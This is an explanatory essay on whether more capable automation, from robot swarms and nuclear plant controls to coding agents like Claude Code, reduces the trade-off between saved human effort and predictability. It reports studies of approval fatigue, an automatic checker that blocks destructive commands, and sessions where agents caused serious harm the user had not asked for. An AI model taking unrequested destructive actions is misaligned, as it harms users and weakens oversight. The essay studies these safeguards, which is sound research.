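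Two equally accurate agents can also leave people with very different amounts of work. Suppose each succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, but one always succeeds on the same 60 while the other has a 60 percent chance on every task. The first agent's operator can learn which 40 tasks to do by hand, but the second agent's operator has to check all 100 results.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they can solve a task in more ways, but acknowledge that this variety can be useful. An agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit, but may adapt less well to an unexpected obstacle.

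Newer models did improve in other ways that help an operator. They broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. On the general tasks, however, their stated confidence did not become noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures, which would have helped an operator decide which results to check.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. But they argue that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder ones. This argument is weaker for an operator whose tasks stay the same, because a system that keeps improving may eventually do those tasks almost perfectly.

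Longer tasks may make an agent's mistakes less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models' on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

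Inconsistent errors can fall even as their share of the total rises. If a model's total error falls from 40 points to 20 while the share due to variance rises from a half to three-quarters, the inconsistent part falls from 20 points to 15. The operator would see fewer mistakes of both kinds, but past mistakes would be a poorer guide to the remaining ones.

### Robot swarms

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that respond to their neighbours and immediate surroundings. The group can do things that no single robot could, without anyone planning each robot's path. Miller extended his case for delegation from drones to swarms in a paper for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2012 symposium, *Human Control of Bioinspired Swarms*. The paper placed delegation and swarm control in a space with three dimensions: workload, unpredictability and competence (roughly,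 adaptiveness).

Any such space gives each system a single level of unpredictability. This is a limitation for swarms, whose individual robots can be unpredictable even when the group is fairly predictable.

A simulation in *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* (Grosh and Goodrich, 2020) can illustrate the difference. Its robots search for good sites much as honeybees look for a nest. An operator can promote a site, but each robot ignores this command about two-thirds of the time, so nobody can tell whether a particular robot will follow it. If 30 robots receive the command and respond independently, about ten will go, and the number will be between 5 and 15 about 95 percent of the time. With 300 robots, it will be between 84 and 116. The likely range therefore narrows from 17–50 percent of the swarm to 28–39 percent.

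But swarm robots soon influence one another. In the simulation, robots that have found a site recruit others to it, so a small early difference can grow until the whole swarm chooses the wrong site. The operator can make every robot considering a site forget it, but only once per simulation. The operators were also simulated, so the study cannot show how demanding the work would be for a person.

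Studies with people suggest that controlling a swarm in detail can be worse than leaving it alone. Grosh and Goodrich describe an experiment by Kolling in which robots were consistently better at gathering resources by themselves than under detailed human control. In research by Coppin, people tended to make a swarm worse at covering an area, but they helped military drones intercept intruders because they were good at anticipating the intruders' intentions.

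*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012) describes how a swarm may need time to settle after one command before it receives another, so even a sensible command can do harm if it comes too soon. In the experiment, operators found it harder to direct a swarm when information about it reached them late, but a display that predicted the swarm's state helped remove this effect. The display made the swarm easier to predict without requiring more commands.

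Brown, Kerman and Goodrich similarly propose that operators manage the patterns a swarm tends to settle into, rather than individual robots. This suits an operator who only needs to predict the overall result, but not a pilot sharing the swarm's airspace.

A more capable system may save the operator little work if they still have to approve every action. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* reports that a Predator drone needed three or more people, while one person could manage ten or twelve Tomahawk missiles. According to research by Cummings, one person could manage far more machines when the systems could act unless the operator objected, instead of waiting for consent. Drones and missiles do different jobs, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference came from dropping the need for consent.

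### Approval requests in coding agents

Developers of coding agents face the same choice. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit a user's files and run commands on their computer. If it asks permission for each action, the user knows what is about to happen and can stop it. But if a job takes 200 actions and each request takes five seconds to read and answer, answering them all takes almost 17 minutes and repeatedly interrupts the user's other work. A more capable agent that can do longer jobs will make more requests, unless its designers adopt something like Horvitz's rule and have it ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

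Users may also come to approve frequent requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a careful user would approve just as many if 97 percent of the actions were harmless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who saw the command late may also have differed from the others, for example by working faster. Even so, the results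 suggest that a long series of requests provides much less protection than one would expect from the number of approvals.

Users are more critical of the agent's plans, and reject 39 percent of them. A plan combines many small decisions into one, and the user sees it before they have put much into the work. Playbook similarly displayed a whole mission before take-off. However, the agent may discover something during the work that the plan does not cover.

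Many users had already opted out of approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all of them off. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making requests the default for most individual and team subscribers. A separate program now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

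In the experiment, this program blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen between the two, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. The company also has a commercial interest in letting its agent run for longer. Still, the results suggest that asking users for approval less often need not lead to more harm, at least when another safeguard takes over.

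### What users discover afterwards

A user who approves fewer actions in advance has more to find out later. If the agent makes a mistake in the 20th of 200 actions, an attentive user who approves each one may catch it immediately. If the mistake goes unnoticed, the agent may build the remaining 180 actions on it.

| What the user reviews | When it takes attention | What the user may discover too late |
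|---|---|---|
| Every action | Throughout the job | Mistakes approved out of habit |
| The plan | Before the job | Departures from the plan and problems it did not anticipate |
| Only risky actions | At occasional moments | Mistakes in actions that looked harmless |
| The finished result | After the job | Anything that nobody can undo |

Experienced users seem to move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

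These figures suggest that experienced users still pay attention. These users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, or because the agent no longer stops to ask for their approval. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, so some interruptions probably came after the agent did something unexpected.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily rather than jumping when new models appeared, which suggests that users' habits and product changes mattered as well as the models' ability.

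Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If the agent asks when it is uncertain, its questions use the operator's attention better than a request before every action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

The best evidence here of a looser trade-off comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff were therefore not simply intervening less and accepting worse results. But the figures do not include the time they spent reading the finished code, or show whether they could predict what the agent would do. Practice may also have helped,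 since Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Software is an unusually favourable case because people can often test a program and restore an earlier version if it fails. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes adjusting oversight to how easily people can check a task and undo its effects. An agent could have more freedom to draft an email than to send one. If a task is too hard to check as a whole, the paper recommends dividing it until each part has a reliable check, such as an automatic test. The operator can then verify the outcome without predicting each action.

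Dividing and checking tasks also takes effort. Tomašev and colleagues note that for short, simple and low-risk tasks, this overhead can exceed the benefit of delegating, as it did for Kirlik's helicopter operators. They also warn that reading long records of an agent's reasoning and switching between jobs make it harder for people to detect errors.

More capable agents may let one person supervise more of them, but the agents may also pass parts of a job to other agents. A small misunderstanding at the start can then spread through several stages before anyone notices. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous instructions instead of passing them on, which would bring back some interruptions. They propose a framework but do not measure whether it would save operators more effort than it adds.

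### Automation in a nuclear control room

Experts at work may cope better with highly automated systems than laboratory results suggest. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) had licensed operating crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

A simulator study tested a related trade-off known as the lumberjack model, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The model predicts that more automation reduces workload and improves routine performance, but also weakens situation awareness and worsens performance when the automation fails. In the study, situation awareness instead rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

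Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defended the model. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies had supported it, although they concede that few of those studies involved real operators in realistic settings. They raise several objections to the nuclear experiment:

- the failure was a valve that did not close, while the automation that guided the crews kept working;
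- there was no measure of routine performance;
- with eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference;
- the test of situation awareness asked which plant readings were important, not what those readings were at the time;
- the crews' own ratings of how far automation left them out of touch with the task did fit the model.

The fault was in a valve and the automation never failed, so the crews did not have to cope with a capable system that behaved unexpectedly. The experiment therefore suggests that reliable automation can help experts deal with a fault elsewhere, but it does not suggest that surprises from the automation itself do little harm.

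In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues studied another complex control task and found that people rated their workload lower as automation increased, even during disruptions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. These results also support the idea that more automation saves effort, but they do not show whether people could foresee what the automation would do.

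Over 20 years of realistic simulator studies, Jamieson and Skraaning found that such models were of little use for predicting how people would perform. Their work also raises a doubt about using explanations to manage more capable systems. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report that transparency helped people work with automated plant components. The same benefits did not appear in a further experiment where the automation carried out procedures itself, which is closer to how an AI agent works.

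### How to tell whether the trade-off has shrunk

A fall in approvals or interruptions does not show that the trade-off has shrunk. The same fall would occur if users stopped paying attention, or if they spent the time they had saved on repairing mistakes later. Researchers would need to measure all three sides of the trade-off, using the same tasks for the old system and the new one. Suppose they obtained these results:

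| Result | Old system | New system A | New system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed well, out of 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Minutes spent instructing and approving, per task | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes spent checking and repairing, per task | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Important actions that users foresaw | 70% | 55% | 70% |

System A has only moved the trade-off. It handles more tasks than the old system, but it still takes 15 minutes of human work per task and is harder for users to predict. System B has reduced the trade-off because it handles more tasks, takes only nine minutes of work per task and is no harder to predict. The first two rows alone would make A and B look equally good.

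Researchers could measure how well users foresee a coding agent's behaviour by asking them before each run which files it will change, whether it will succeed and whether it will do anything they cannot undo, then comparing their answers with what happened. Repeating each task, as Rabanser and colleagues did, would show how much of the uncertainty came from the agent's inconsistency and how much from users not knowing it well enough.

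The researchers would also have to assign the two systems to users at random, since people who choose to let an agent run freely may be more skilled or have safer tasks. They should keep counting repairs for some weeks, because users may not find a mistake on the day the agent makes it.

A second comparison should let people choose their own tasks. If they give a better system longer and harder jobs, the trade-off might shrink on the old tasks while they do as much checking and face as many surprises at work as before.
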